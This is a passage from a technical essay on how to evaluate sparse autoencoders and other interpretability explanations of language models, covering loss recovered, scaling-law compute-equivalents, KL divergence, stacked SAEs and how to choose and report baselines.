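Doing this for both the original and the substituted loss and dividing one result by the other cancels k:

$$\text{compute-equivalent} = \frac{C_{\text{sub}}}{C_{\text{orig}}} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{orig}} - E}{L_{\text{sub}} - E}\right)^{1/a}$$

L_orig is the original loss and L_sub is the substituted loss. C_orig and C_sub are the corresponding amounts of compute under the law. The difference L_orig − E is the original model's reducible loss, the part that more compute could still remove.

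### Where E and a come from

The most widely used law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. People often call it the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model the team then built to test its conclusions. It has separate terms for a model's size and its training text:

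$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The middle term is the loss due to the model's finite size, and the last is the loss due to training on a finite amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, which is the loss a perfect predictor would have.

Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. The best choice is the one where moving a little compute from one to the other no longer helps, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Along the line of best choices, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D grows as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting these into the law makes both terms shrink at the same rate, as C^(−a), with

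$$a = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha + \beta}$$

The fit by Hoffmann and colleagues has E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so a ≈ 0.154 and 1/a ≈ 6.5. (They use the letter a for a different number, the exponent on N.) Raising a ratio to the power of 6.5 magnifies small differences, so the compute-equivalent drops to a half when the remaining gap is 11% of the reducible loss, and to a tenth when it is 42%.

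This law avoids one problem with checkpoints, because Hoffmann and colleagues matched the length of each learning-rate schedule to the length of the run.

### The GPT-4 autoencoder

OpenAI's GPT-4 result is the best-known use of this kind of conversion. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream activations over 40 billion tokens, taken five-sixths of the way through the model. Replacing those activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, a figure the paper gives only in a footnote, "for completeness".

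OpenAI's researchers preferred the compute figure because zero ablation produces such a high loss that even a very poor explanation can score well. The company's public announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, also lists the compute figure among the limitations of the work.

Gao and colleagues had a series of smaller models with the same architecture and training setup as GPT-4, which is what a good conversion needs. But they didn't publish GPT-4's original loss, its substituted loss or the curve they used to convert them, so nobody outside OpenAI can check the 10% or put an error range on it. It also isn't clear whether they measured the curve on equally short contexts. The team used 64 tokens of context in all its experiments, and a curve measured on longer text would have lower losses throughout.

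The team also ran out of compute before the autoencoder converged. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites the 10% as grounds for substantial concern about the accuracy of SAEs in general, but one undertrained autoencoder with unpublished losses is weak evidence for such a broad concern.

### How 98% and 10% can both be right

An example with made-up losses shows that the two GPT-4 numbers are compatible. Suppose a model has an original loss of 2.0 nats and a floor loss of 10.8, the loss of a uniform guess over about 50,000 tokens, so the scale spans 8.8 nats. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, the reducible loss is 2.0 − 1.69 = 0.31 nats. Cutting compute tenfold multiplies the reducible loss by 10^0.154 ≈ 1.42, which adds 0.13 nats to the total loss. That is 1.5% of the scale, so the score is 98.5%.

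| Compute-equivalent | Remaining gap (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03 | 99.6% |
| 10% | 0.13 | 98.5% |
| 1% | 0.32 | 96.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.59 | 93.3% |

On these numbers, the substituted model predicts text only as well as one trained with a thousandth of the original model's compute. A reader who sees only the 93% figure might well overestimate how much of the model's behavior the explanation captures.

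None of these losses are GPT-4's, but the two published figures put one constraint on its actual losses. The gap must be 1.8% of the scale and, if a is 0.154, 42% of the reducible loss, so GPT-4's reducible loss would be about 4% of the scale. That could mean 0.37 nats on an 8.8-nat scale, or 1.2 nats on a 27.8-nat scale like the one at layer 13 of Gemma-7B. Neither is absurd, so the two figures are believable together, but we can't work out GPT-4's actual losses from them.

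### The same gap in a weak model and a strong one

A gap in nats costs more compute the closer the original model is to the irreducible loss. The table converts a gap of 0.1 nats, still using Hoffmann and colleagues' fit and a floor of 10.8:

| Original loss minus E (nats) | Original loss (nats) | Compute-equivalent | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.79 | 1% | 98.9% |
| 0.2 | 1.89 | 7% | 98.9% |
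| 0.5 | 2.19 | 31% | 98.8% |
| 1.0 | 2.69 | 54% | 98.8% |
| 2.0 | 3.69 | 73% | 98.6% |

Lowering loss by another 0.1 nats takes much more compute for a strong model than for a weak one. The model that keeps 73% of its compute has the lowest loss-recovered score in the table, because its higher original loss slightly narrows the range the score is measured over. So explanations that leave the same gap in nats for a small model and a large one are not equally good, at least by this measure.

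Within a single model this complication disappears, and ranking SAEs by compute-equivalent gives the same order as ranking them by remaining gap.

### How much depends on the irreducible loss

The conversion is very sensitive to E, which nobody can observe directly. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce Hoffmann and colleagues' fit. They recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published plot, then fitted the same formula and got E = 1.82, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which gives a ≈ 0.178.

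The original team later confirmed that the fits differed because its software had averaged the errors instead of summing them, so it stopped before reaching the best values. The refit is the safer default. It implies that a developer should use about 20 training tokens per parameter, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods and with how they trained Chinchilla. Their published formula implies about 70.

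*Chinchilla Scaling* also recovers the unrounded values of the original fit (E = 1.6934, α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849). Rounding made that fit's loss predictions much worse, but it hardly changes the compute-equivalent, which is 10% in the example above with either set of values.

Switching to the refit does affect it. With an original loss of 2.0 nats, the gap of 0.13 nats that meant 10% of the compute now means 5%. A third fit makes it lower still. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the formula to runs on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, with α and β forced to be equal. Its coefficients work out to E ≈ 1.87 and a ≈ 0.176. The last three columns convert the same 0.13-nat gap at three original losses:

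| Fit | E | a | Original loss 2.0 | Original loss 2.5 | Original loss 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.154 | 10% | 38% | 54% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.178 | 5% | 38% | 56% |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.87 | 0.176 | 2% | 35% | 54% |

The choice of fit barely matters at a loss of 3.0 nats, but at 2.0 nats it changes the compute estimate fivefold, because the three fits give reducible losses of 0.31, 0.18 and 0.13 nats. The conversion is therefore least certain for the strongest models, where people most want to use it.

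Comparing the first two rows understates the effect of E, because the new exponent partly offsets it. Changing only E would have lowered the 10% to 3%, and changing only the exponent would have raised it to 14%. Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03. Shifting E by that much in either direction, with the exponent held fixed, changes their 5% to between 3% and 7%. This isn't a proper error range, because in a fit like this a different E normally comes with different exponents. A better range would come from refitting the law to many resampled versions of the data, as they did for their standard errors, and converting the gap with each refit.

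The Chinchilla law can be reliable for planning a training run and still be unreliable for converting a loss gap into compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways and found its guidance robust, but that guidance is about how to split a budget between parameters and text. E doesn't affect the best split, because it adds the same amount to every model's loss. The plot that Besiroglu and colleagues used has a colour scale running from 2 to 5 nats, so E lies below every loss it shows.

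### Borrowing someone else's fit

E also depends on the text and the tokenizer. If a tokenizer splits the same text into 10% more tokens, an irreducible loss of 1.69 nats per token becomes 1.54. For a model with a loss of 2.0 nats per token, this change would raise the estimated reducible loss by about half, from 0.31 to 0.46 nats.

You can quickly check a borrowed scaling law by using it to predict the original model's loss. For Pythia-2.8B, which was trained on 300 billion tokens, the two Chinchilla fits predict 2.17 and 2.20 nats, but its loss in the Gated SAE results was about 1.9. For Pythia-6.9B they predict 2.10 and 2.13, but Delisle and Tan measured 2.97 on their short Wikipedia passages. The predictions are too high for the first evaluation and much too low for the second, so neither fit should be used to calculate compute for these models. Using them anyway would put Pythia-6.9B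 with its SAE at 33% or 35% of the compute, whereas comparing it with other Pythia models gave 18%.

Measuring the loss of one well-matched smaller model removes most of the uncertainty. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.0 nats, a model from the same family trained with a tenth of the compute has 2.13, and the substituted loss is 2.07. The three fits in the table above give compute-equivalents of 27%, 16% and 9%. If we keep each fit's value of E but choose the value of a that makes the curve pass through both measured models, the estimates become 26%, 25% and 24%. A straight line between the two models on a logarithmic compute scale, which doesn't use E, gives 29%, so the choice of curve matters less when there are measured losses on both sides of the substituted loss.

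### Compute-equivalent to which model?

The compute-equivalent formula assumes that the real model and the hypothetical weaker one were each trained with the model size and amount of text that minimize loss for the compute used. But developers often train a smaller model on much more text than this, because it takes less compute to run.

Take an invented model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, or about 286 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit predicts a loss of 2.06 nats. The best-proportioned model with that loss would need only 54% as much compute. If an SAE adds 0.13 nats, several models could serve as the weaker one:

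| Comparison model with the substituted loss | Share of the original's actual compute |
|---|---|
| Same training text, fewer parameters | 21% |
| Same size, less training text | 5.1% |
| Best proportions for its compute | 5.0% |

The formula gives 9%, because its denominator is the least compute that could train a model to the original loss. Multiplying by 54% gives the 5.0% in the last row.

Comparing the model with siblings trained on the same text would give the 21% figure. That figure is so much higher because the model already has more text than it can use well, and a smaller sibling still trains on all of it. Training on less text reaches the same loss with much less compute. A compute-equivalent needs to specify which of the four figures it is, since all of them describe the same SAE.

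### Bushnaq's estimate for SAEs in general

After the GPT-4 result came out, Lucius Bushnaq, whose team split a language model into 38,912 pieces, guessed in an online discussion that most SAEs leave a model with the equivalent of 1% to 10% of its original training compute, or less. The GPT-4 autoencoder's 10% was the best result he knew of, and he would have been quite surprised to see 50% on any model that wasn't tiny.

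He extrapolated this himself from Chinchilla curves, assuming optimal use of compute. He hadn't measured a sample of SAEs, and he said most papers' scores were hard to convert, partly because the papers often leave out the original loss or the floor. He also pointed out that the estimate is for one SAE at one layer, so studying connections between features at several layers would probably widen the gap.

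Rajamanoharan and colleagues' SAEs for Gemma-7B allow a rough test, because the paper lists all the losses. The original loss is 2.54 nats in each case.

| Site in Gemma-7B, layer 13 | Loss recovered | Remaining gap (nats) | Compute-equivalent, original fit | Compute-equivalent, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, standard SAE | 97.7% | 0.652 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Residual stream, Gated SAE | 98.3% | 0.47 | 6% | 6% |
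| MLP, standard SAE | 51.0% | 0.0221 | 85% | 85% |
| Attention, standard SAE | 60.8% | 0.0055 | 96% | 96% |

Both residual-stream SAEs fall inside Bushnaq's range. The gated design looks like a much bigger improvement when measured in compute, since it more than doubles the compute-equivalent while adding less than a percentage point of loss recovered. The other two rows are far above the range, but Bushnaq's claim was about the residual stream, and Gemma-7B barely uses these two components on this text.

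These conversions use fits made for a different text and tokenizer, so the close agreement between the last two columns mostly reflects how far 2.54 nats is from both values of E. If the irreducible loss on this test text is higher than both values, all the percentages are too high. This is quite possible because the text differs so much from Gemma's training data.

The Pythia models fit his guess less well. Pythia-1.4B with Delisle and Tan's SAE matched a model 57% to 69% of its size, which would also have used 57% to 69% of the compute, since every Pythia model trained on the same amount of text. Whether 1.4 billion parameters counts as tiny is debatable. His range looks plausible for residual-stream SAEs in strong models, where improving the loss by a tenth of a nat takes a lot of compute, but it is probably too pessimistic for weaker models.

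### Is the conversion worth the cost?

Conmy objected mainly that leogao's compute measure is harder to calculate than loss recovered. A researcher can calculate loss recovered from the SAE and the model it belongs to, but a compute-equivalent also requires facts about smaller language models. Conmy expected the compute measure to be a useful but resource-intensive alternative to loss recovered and didn't think it should replace it.

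leogao didn't consider this a big problem, because smaller models are cheap compared with the large one and many families already include them. For public families such as Pythia this is clearly right, and the extra cost is a few evaluation runs. Training new models is another matter. Four of them, with 10%, 3%, 1% and 0.3% of the original's compute, would add up to about 14% of the original training cost. That is affordable for a developer who needs such models for planning anyway, and out of reach for an outside group studying someone else's large model. But the cost doesn't grow with the number of SAEs, since one set of smaller models serves for every explanation of the original model on the same text.

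Training only very small models and extrapolating takes less compute but is risky. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on runs larger than those used to fit it and found that its predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew. Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed that the relationship between compute and the lowest achievable loss curves slightly, so a line fitted to very small models differs from one fitted to larger models. It is better to use the compute to train a model whose loss is close to the substituted loss.

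Neel Nanda liked the idea of a compute measure but said it was a pain to get the scaling laws precise enough. The imprecision seems a more serious problem than the cost. A lab can pay for smaller models, but three published fits convert the same gap to 2%, 5% and 10%. Readers given only one figure, with no error range, can conclude little more than that the value is around a tenth or less.

Conmy also objected that compute-equivalents don't transfer well between sites, because an attention SAE affects the loss much less than a residual-stream SAE. He withdrew this objection after leogao's reply, noting that anyone could rescale the compute figure too. In Gemma-7B's layer-13 attention block, for example, zero ablation leaves a compute-equivalent of about 90% on the original Chinchilla fit, and the SAE leaves 96%. Counting the 90% as zero gives the SAE a score of about 60%, almost the same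 as its ordinary loss-recovered figure of 61%. The scaling law is close to a straight line over the whole range for a component this small, so rescaling the compute figure roughly reproduces the original percentage, along with its dependence on zero ablation.

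## What an equal loss does not show

GPT-4 with an autoencoder inserted has a compute-equivalent of 10%. This figure only compares two average losses, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI understood 10% of GPT-4. It doesn't show which predictions got worse, or whether anyone can interpret the features that preserved the others. The figure would be the same whether nobody had ever looked at the autoencoder's features or all of them had accurate labels.

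A model can learn much more than a tenth of what it will eventually learn in the first tenth of its training compute. In Bushnaq and colleagues' small transformer, the first tenth of training achieved about 96% of the total improvement over a uniform guess.

### Equal averages, different mistakes

Suppose a large model has an average loss of 1.0 nats on five tokens. An SAE raises it to 1.5, which is also the loss of a smaller model from the same family. These invented losses fit that description:

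| Token to predict | Original model | With SAE | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "of" after "because" | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| An ordinary adjective | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| A name last used several paragraphs ago | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| The capital of a small country | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| The result of a multiplication | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Average | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With the SAE, the large model still gives the correct capital a probability of 33%, compared with 9% for the smaller model. But it has mostly lost the ability to track the name, which the smaller model does well. The two models have the same average loss, but their losses differ by 0.72 nats on the typical token. This SAE would be suitable for studying factual recall but not how the model tracks names.

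An average can also hide a split within a single task. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary study of Gemma-2-2B, tested a circuit, meaning a subset of the model's internal steps that should be enough to perform a task. The task was to continue phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate" with a verb that agrees with "girls". The score was calculated like loss recovered, but used the model's preference for the correct verb instead of the loss.

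A circuit of about 1,000 nodes scored 0.833 on average. Many individual scores were far outside the range from 0 to 1, because the formula divides by a number close to zero when the model gives the candidate verbs similar probabilities. On the prompts where the model gave one verb a much higher probability, the average was only 0.526. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest, so the average does not describe how it performs on a typical prompt.

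### Loss and KL divergence

Loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the token that comes next in the text. Suppose a model reads "The cat sat" and gives "down" a probability of 0.5, "quietly" 0.4 and "still" 0.1. With an SAE inserted, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the text continues with "down", the loss is 0.69 nats in both cases, so the SAE appears perfect even though it has swapped the probabilities of "quietly" and "still".

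KL divergence compares all the probabilities. If the original model gives token t a probability of p(t) and the substituted model gives it q(t), then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

This is zero when the two models agree on every token and positive otherwise. In the example it is 0.4 ln 4 + 0.1 ln 0.25 ≈ 0.42 nats.

If the next token were drawn from the original model's predictions instead of from human text, the expected rise in loss would equal the KL divergence. KL therefore measures how far the substituted model's predictions are from the original's, while the gap in loss, which unlike KL can be negative, measures how much worse the substituted model predicts human text.

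A reconstruction can also improve the model's loss while matching its original predictions poorly, so a loss-recovered score above 100% is not evidence of better fidelity. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose reconstructions improve the loss. With 64 active features, its KL divergence from the original model is 495 in the paper's units, against 109 for an SAE that keeps only the strongest features. The paper attributes this to the reconstruction dropping parts of the activation that don't help prediction, which shifts probability towards the correct token. That could be useful in a model people want to run, but it's a drawback in an explanation, because the original model's mistakes and uncertainty are part of what needs explaining.

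Wes Gurnee, who studied SAE errors in 2024, considered loss recovered a worse measure than KL divergence because a faithful reconstruction should preserve every token's probability. A commenter wasn't sure that SAEs should be so faithful, since a substitution that makes the correct token less likely has probably damaged something that serves a purpose in the model, whereas changes among the wrong tokens may be noise. But the commenter was torn, because a model's confident mistakes may be worth explaining too, and loss can miss changes in them. The reply was that KL already gives little weight to tokens the original model assigned low probability.

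KL seems the better measure of fidelity to a particular model, but scaling laws and n-gram baselines are expressed in loss. A smaller sibling can provide a baseline for both KL and loss. If the sibling and the substituted model have the same loss, but the substituted model has a much lower KL from the original, then the substituted model has preserved behavior of the original that the sibling doesn't share.

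### SAE errors and random errors

Gurnee tested whether an SAE's errors are worse than random errors of the same size. Using Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small, he measured the distance between each activation and its reconstruction. He then compared the effect of replacing the activation with its reconstruction to the effect of replacing it with a random point at the same distance, over 2 million tokens.

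In the residual stream, the SAE's reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points, depending on the layer, and two to four times as much extra loss. For SAEs on attention outputs, the KL ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Errors accumulating across tokens can't be the whole cause, because the residual-stream ratio stayed above 2 even when he replaced only one token's activation. At layer 6, many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random point, but others did far more.

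Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, questioned the comparison. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. They instead moved each activation along the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the data, or between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Both kinds of shift changed GPT-2's predictions more than Gurnee's noise did. At layer 6 their effect was close to that of an SAE error of the same length, though the match varied considerably between layers.

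SAE errors are therefore probably not unusually harmful compared with other errors in directions that the model uses. This helps explain the extra damage but doesn't reduce it.

The errors are also systematic. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. Larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones. An SAE therefore has weaknesses that a smaller language model needn't have and that a larger SAE may well share.

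### Perfect scores that explain nothing

An "explanation" that copies every activation unchanged recovers 100% of the loss. Its KL divergence is zero, its compute-equivalent is 100%, and it performs better than every smaller model in the same family. A better baseline can't distinguish this copy from a real explanation, because the substituted model is identical to the original. Detecting the copy requires a measure of simplicity, such as the number of active features.

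Even that measure is easy to game when used alone. An SAE with a separate feature for every activation in the test text could reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature, but it would just be a list of those activations. The total number of features and the score on new text therefore matter too.

Circuit studies often use a partial form of copying, in which researchers add back the part of the activation that the SAE missed as an "error node". With every error node in place, the model's output matches the original exactly, however bad the SAEs are. In *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, removing the error nodes from the residual stream completely destroyed performance on the verb task. Restoring a narrow group of SAE features in later-middle layers repaired it, which suggests that the uninterpreted errors had supplied information those features needed.

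Several recent results show how little a good reconstruction guarantees, even from a sparse SAE:

- *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compared SAEs on trained Pythia models with SAEs on transformers whose weights were random. In many settings, their reconstruction scores and automatic interpretability scores were similar, although the random models had learned nothing.
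- *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* found that when compute was limited, reconstruction could appear to have converged while features from different random seeds were barely more alike than random ones.
- Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-160M that include one with 95.6% of the loss recovered and one with 96.0%. On a test of whether removing features can rid a classifier of a misleading cue, the first scored 0.204 and the second −0.119.

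An explanation can also match a model's outputs perfectly and be wrong about how the model produces them. Researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means "exactly one of the two is true". The first layer computes intermediate values for the two XORs, and the second combines them. The researchers then trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can write to all later ones. It reproduced the network's output on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table from inputs to answers, so its explanation left out the network's second step.

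### Several SAEs at once

Most published scores cover a single layer. Explaining the whole model would mean replacing many layers at once, which raises the loss far more. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) inserted up to 15 SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B, each with 131,072 features, 50 of them active at a time.

| SAEs inserted | Loss (nats) | Loss after fine-tuning the model (nats) |
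|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| 5 | 9.88 | 2.94 |
| 7 | 7.83 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 9.89 | 3.36 |
| 15 | 11.00 | 5.78 |

With 15 SAEs and no fine-tuning, the model is only a little better than a uniform guess over its vocabulary, which would have a loss of about 11.8 nats. Five SAEs increase the loss more than seven do, probably because the two sets are at different layers.

In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) replaced sets of four, five and seven layers in Gemma-2-9B. Ordinary SAEs raised the loss by 1.59 to 2.37 nats. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a single SAE in the same model added only 0.080 nats, although on different text. The loss rises more with several SAEs partly because each one after the first receives activations that earlier SAEs have distorted, which differ from those it trained on.

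Poduval and colleagues cut the increase in loss to between 0.74 and 1.09 nats by training each later SAE only on the part of the activation that a linear function of the previous selected layer couldn't predict. When each of these new SAEs received clean activations from an unmodified run, the increase was at most 0.058 nats. Excellent results on clean activations can therefore be weak evidence of how well the SAEs perform together.

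Adding up the costs of single layers doesn't give the joint cost either. Poduval and colleagues measure the discrepancy as

$$OI(S) = \Delta_S - \sum_{\ell \in S} \Delta_{\{\ell\}}$$

Δ_S is the rise in loss from replacing all the layers in the set S together, and the sum adds the rises from replacing each layer alone. A commenter on Bloom's SAEs had worried that the errors might add up worse than linearly. For ordinary SAEs at four layers of Pythia-1.4B, the joint damage was instead well below the sum. SAEs at different layers may lose some of the same information, which the model can only lose once. In Llama, the jump from 3.55 to 9.88 nats looks much worse than additive, but the different choices of layers mean this isn't a clean test. Because the joint loss can be below the sum, and possibly above it, it has to be measured directly.

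### Fine-tuning the model around the SAE

Chen and colleagues reduced these losses by changing the language model and leaving the SAEs alone. Their method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$\hat{h}(x) = W_0 x + A B x$$

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank of AB is 64, W₀ contains 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together contain about half a million. The team trained only A and B, on 15 million tokens, to minimise the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE.

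For single SAEs in Gemma 2 models, this closed 30% to 55% of the remaining gap. Adapting only the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers. The loss improved on average but got worse on 37% of tokens.

In these Gemma experiments, the team adapted only layers after the SAE. For any given text, the SAE therefore receives the same activations as before, and the same features are active with the same strengths. The whole improvement comes from later layers compensating for what the SAE leaves out, so the higher score isn't evidence that the features describe the original model any better.

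Chen and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability researchers usually study a frozen model, and that changing it may be unacceptable for some purposes. They argue that if someone intends to run a model with an SAE inserted, fine-tuning brings its behavior closer to the original. They also found that the activations after the SAE moved slightly closer to the original ones, so the adapted model doesn't seem to produce the same predictions in a completely different way. This is a good case for the method if people will use the adapted model, but for a claim about the original model, the relevant loss is the one before fine-tuning.

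### Does the loss have to be competitive?

In the discussion of Bloom's SAEs, one commenter questioned whether comparisons with smaller models matter. These comparisons make sense if the goal is a fully interpretable model that predicts all kinds of text competitively. But researchers also use SAEs to explain narrow tasks, monitor a model, detect lies or steer a model by changing its features, and none of these uses requires a competitive loss.

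Lucius Bushnaq replied that without competitive loss across the full range of text, he wouldn't trust that the features were the variables the model computes with. He starts from the extreme case where the test covers only a single token, so the activations at each layer lie along one line. A researcher can call that line a feature, connect it to the corresponding line in the next layer, and get a perfect reconstruction. The resulting explanation is nonsense and won't predict what the model does on any other prompt.

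Nobody trains SAEs on one token, but Bushnaq worried that a milder version of the problem would persist. A network has limited space to store algorithms, so it probably reuses general ones across many tasks. If researchers need a different set of features for every narrow task, and those sets don't combine into a good reconstruction of the whole, they have probably missed the general algorithms. Predictions about deception, for example, could then be unreliable. He thought competitive loss was necessary but not sufficient.

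The other commenter thought it plausible that the most capable models work by combining a huge number of crude heuristics, in which case narrow explanations could be correct without fitting together neatly. They also pointed out that existing explanations of narrow tasks generalise fairly well, including to adversarial examples, so the single-token case didn't fairly describe the field. Both sides were speculating about how large models work, and the commenter admitted that neither could easily prove the other wrong.

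The disagreement partly reflects different aims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims at particular safety tasks, from "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at a complete understanding of the mechanism. A researcher can validate a lie detector on new examples of lying, and a poor reconstruction of recipes or legal documents doesn't count against it. Bushnaq's doubts apply to the further claim that the detector's features are how the model represents lying. That claim needs evidence from prompts unlike the ones used to find the features, and a large loss across ordinary text is a reason to doubt it.

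### Tasks that the smaller model fails

Another option is to keep the smaller model as a baseline but compare performance on a task instead of average loss. This came up in response to *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a December 2023 debate about whether the field was close to producing anything useful. One opening position was that it probably wasn't, because its explanations accounted for too little of models' performance. One estimate in the debate was that an explanation capturing less than 98% of GPT-4's performance on web text, measured from a unigram or bigram baseline, would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5.

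A commenter was less concerned, because the full range of text doesn't matter when explaining a narrow task. The person who replied agreed and suggested a test using a task such as APPS, a collection of programming problems. If GPT-3.5 does half as well as GPT-4 on the task, an explanation that preserves 80% of GPT-4's performance must have captured something that GPT-3.5 lacks. With GPT-3.5 as the floor, that explanation would score (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 60%.

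According to the same reply, preserving 80% of performance on such a task is much harder than recovering 80% of the loss on web text. Suppose a model must write one particular 200-token program. To keep 80% of the original probability of writing it, the substituted model can add no more than ln(1/0.8)/200 ≈ 0.001 nats of loss per token on average. The limit is looser for real problems, which have many correct solutions, but small errors still compound over a long answer.

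The commenter was also optimistic because a dangerous ability might appear abruptly between one generation of models and the next. An explanation of the newer model could then lose a lot of average performance and still reveal something the older model doesn't have. The reply expressed doubt that this would matter much in practice.

Chen and colleagues' results allow a version of this comparison for Gemma 2. Before any fine-tuning, they tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. The last column is calculated from these scores, with the next smaller Gemma 2 model as 0%.

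| Model and test | Original | With SAE | Next smaller model | Score with smaller model as 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, MMLU | 70.0 | 64.2 | 49.3 | 72% |
| Gemma-2-9B, HellaSwag | 61.2 | 58.3 | 55.0 | 53% |
| Gemma-2-27B, MMLU | 72.1 | 70.9 | 70.0 | 43% |
| Gemma-2-27B, HellaSwag | 65.3 | 61.0 | 61.2 | −5% |

With its SAE, Gemma-2-9B answers far more MMLU questions correctly than Gemma-2-2B, so it has kept a lot of knowledge that the smaller model lacks. On HellaSwag, the 27B model with its SAE does no better than the unmodified 9B model. The 27B model's figure of 43% on MMLU means very little, because the unmodified 27B and 9B models are only 2.1 points apart and each accuracy has a standard error of 0.3 or 0.4 points. The unmodified 9B and 2B models are 20.7 points apart. This difference in gap size is why the proposal specifies tasks where the smaller model does much worse.

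## Choosing a baseline and reporting the result

Few papers need every baseline. The right baseline depends on the paper's claim, since a percentage that settles one claim can be nearly useless for evaluating another.

### Matching the baseline to the claim

Many papers claim only that one method beats another at a particular layer. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026), for example, compares two ways of training an SAE for GPT-2 large. For this kind of claim, the remaining gap in nats is enough, as long as both SAEs have the same number of active features and are tested on the same text.

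A percentage adds nothing to a comparison between two SAEs at the same site, and it can make the difference look smaller than it is. Mendoza-Smith compares a compressed SAE at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-3B with an ordinary SAE that has far fewer features but the same number of learned parameters. When a slow, accurate search procedure chooses the active features, the compressed SAE leads by 0.5 percentage points of loss recovered. At that site, 0% and 100% are 13.69 nats apart, so the lead is about 0.07 nats. That is a noticeable amount, but it could be noise, because the paper states only that the standard deviation between training runs for SAEs at this layer is below 2 points, or 0.27 nats.

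The training objectives should match too. Bushnaq and colleagues trained their subcomponents to reproduce the model's predictions, but trained transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations. When they replaced all four of the model's MLP layers at once, the subcomponents raised the loss less than the transcoders did at the same sparsity. Under matched objectives, the subcomponents no longer did better in every comparison.

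To claim that an explanation accounts for most of a model, researchers need an explanation that covers most of the model and a weaker reference to compare it with, which can be a smaller sibling, an earlier checkpoint or a compute-equivalent. A single SAE can't support this claim however well it scores, because the other layers run as usual. Even Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition leaves out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, so it covers at most about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters. For a claim about a single component, researchers need to report any compute figure together with the loss when that component is ablated.

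A claim that an SAE is good enough for a task requires a score on that task, and the smaller model used for comparison has to do badly on it. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind (2025) hopes that researchers will use them to audit AI agents and to develop defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Average loss on web text is weak evidence that an SAE is good enough for these uses. A better test would use jailbreaks that the 27B model resists and a smaller Gemma 3 model doesn't, then count how many the 27B model still resists with the SAE in place.

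### What to report

Readers often want to test a different claim from the one a paper makes. They can do that if the paper gives:

- The original, substituted and floor losses in nats, to at least three decimal places. A reader can then recompute the percentage or replace the floor with another one.
- How the researchers made the floor. "Zero ablation" is a complete description, but for mean or resample ablation a reader also needs to know which text the replacement values came from.
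- The evaluation text, the number of tokens, the context length and any tokens left out. With these, a reader can run a smaller model on the same test and estimate the sampling error.
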